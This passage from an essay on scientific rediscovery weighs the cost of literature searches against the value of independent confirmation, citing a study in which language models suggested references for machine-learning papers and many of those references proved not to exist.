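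The same paper describes a 2024 experiment that matters more for rediscovery. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for 166 machine-learning papers, and only 64% to 68% of these were real. The real ones had a median of 1,326 more citations than the works the papers had cited. A tool with that bias would tend to recommend Bradley and Terry, whom roboticists already cite, before a specialised marketing paper.

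### When rediscovery is worth tolerating

It may be reasonable to accept some rediscovery, because searching also takes time. At 14% precision, a researcher opens about seven papers for each relevant one. If a search takes 20 hours and has a 5% chance of turning up a useful method, the method has to save more than 400 hours for the search to save time on average. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* adds that trawling the literature for connections can easily produce false discoveries, and that few people have the patience and judgement to do it well by hand.

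Rediscovery can also provide independent confirmation of what the two fields learned about people. Hauser and Toubia's product ratings and Bıyık and colleagues' robot studies both suggest that people struggle with closely matched options. The studies used different people, tasks and measures, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Smalheiser and colleagues make a related point about medicine, where several separate case reports of the same effect suggest that it is real.

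The argument is much weaker for formulas. Anyone can check the algebra behind volume removal, so deriving it twice adds almost nothing. Both fields also came to favour balanced questions, but their agreement didn't prevent the hard-question problem.

Rediscovery can usefully confirm an earlier result only if someone notices that the two results agree. A second, shorter literature search is therefore worthwhile once a method works, because the researchers then have an exact formula to look for. The search comes too late to save them the effort of inventing the method, but they can still compare it with the older one before they publish.
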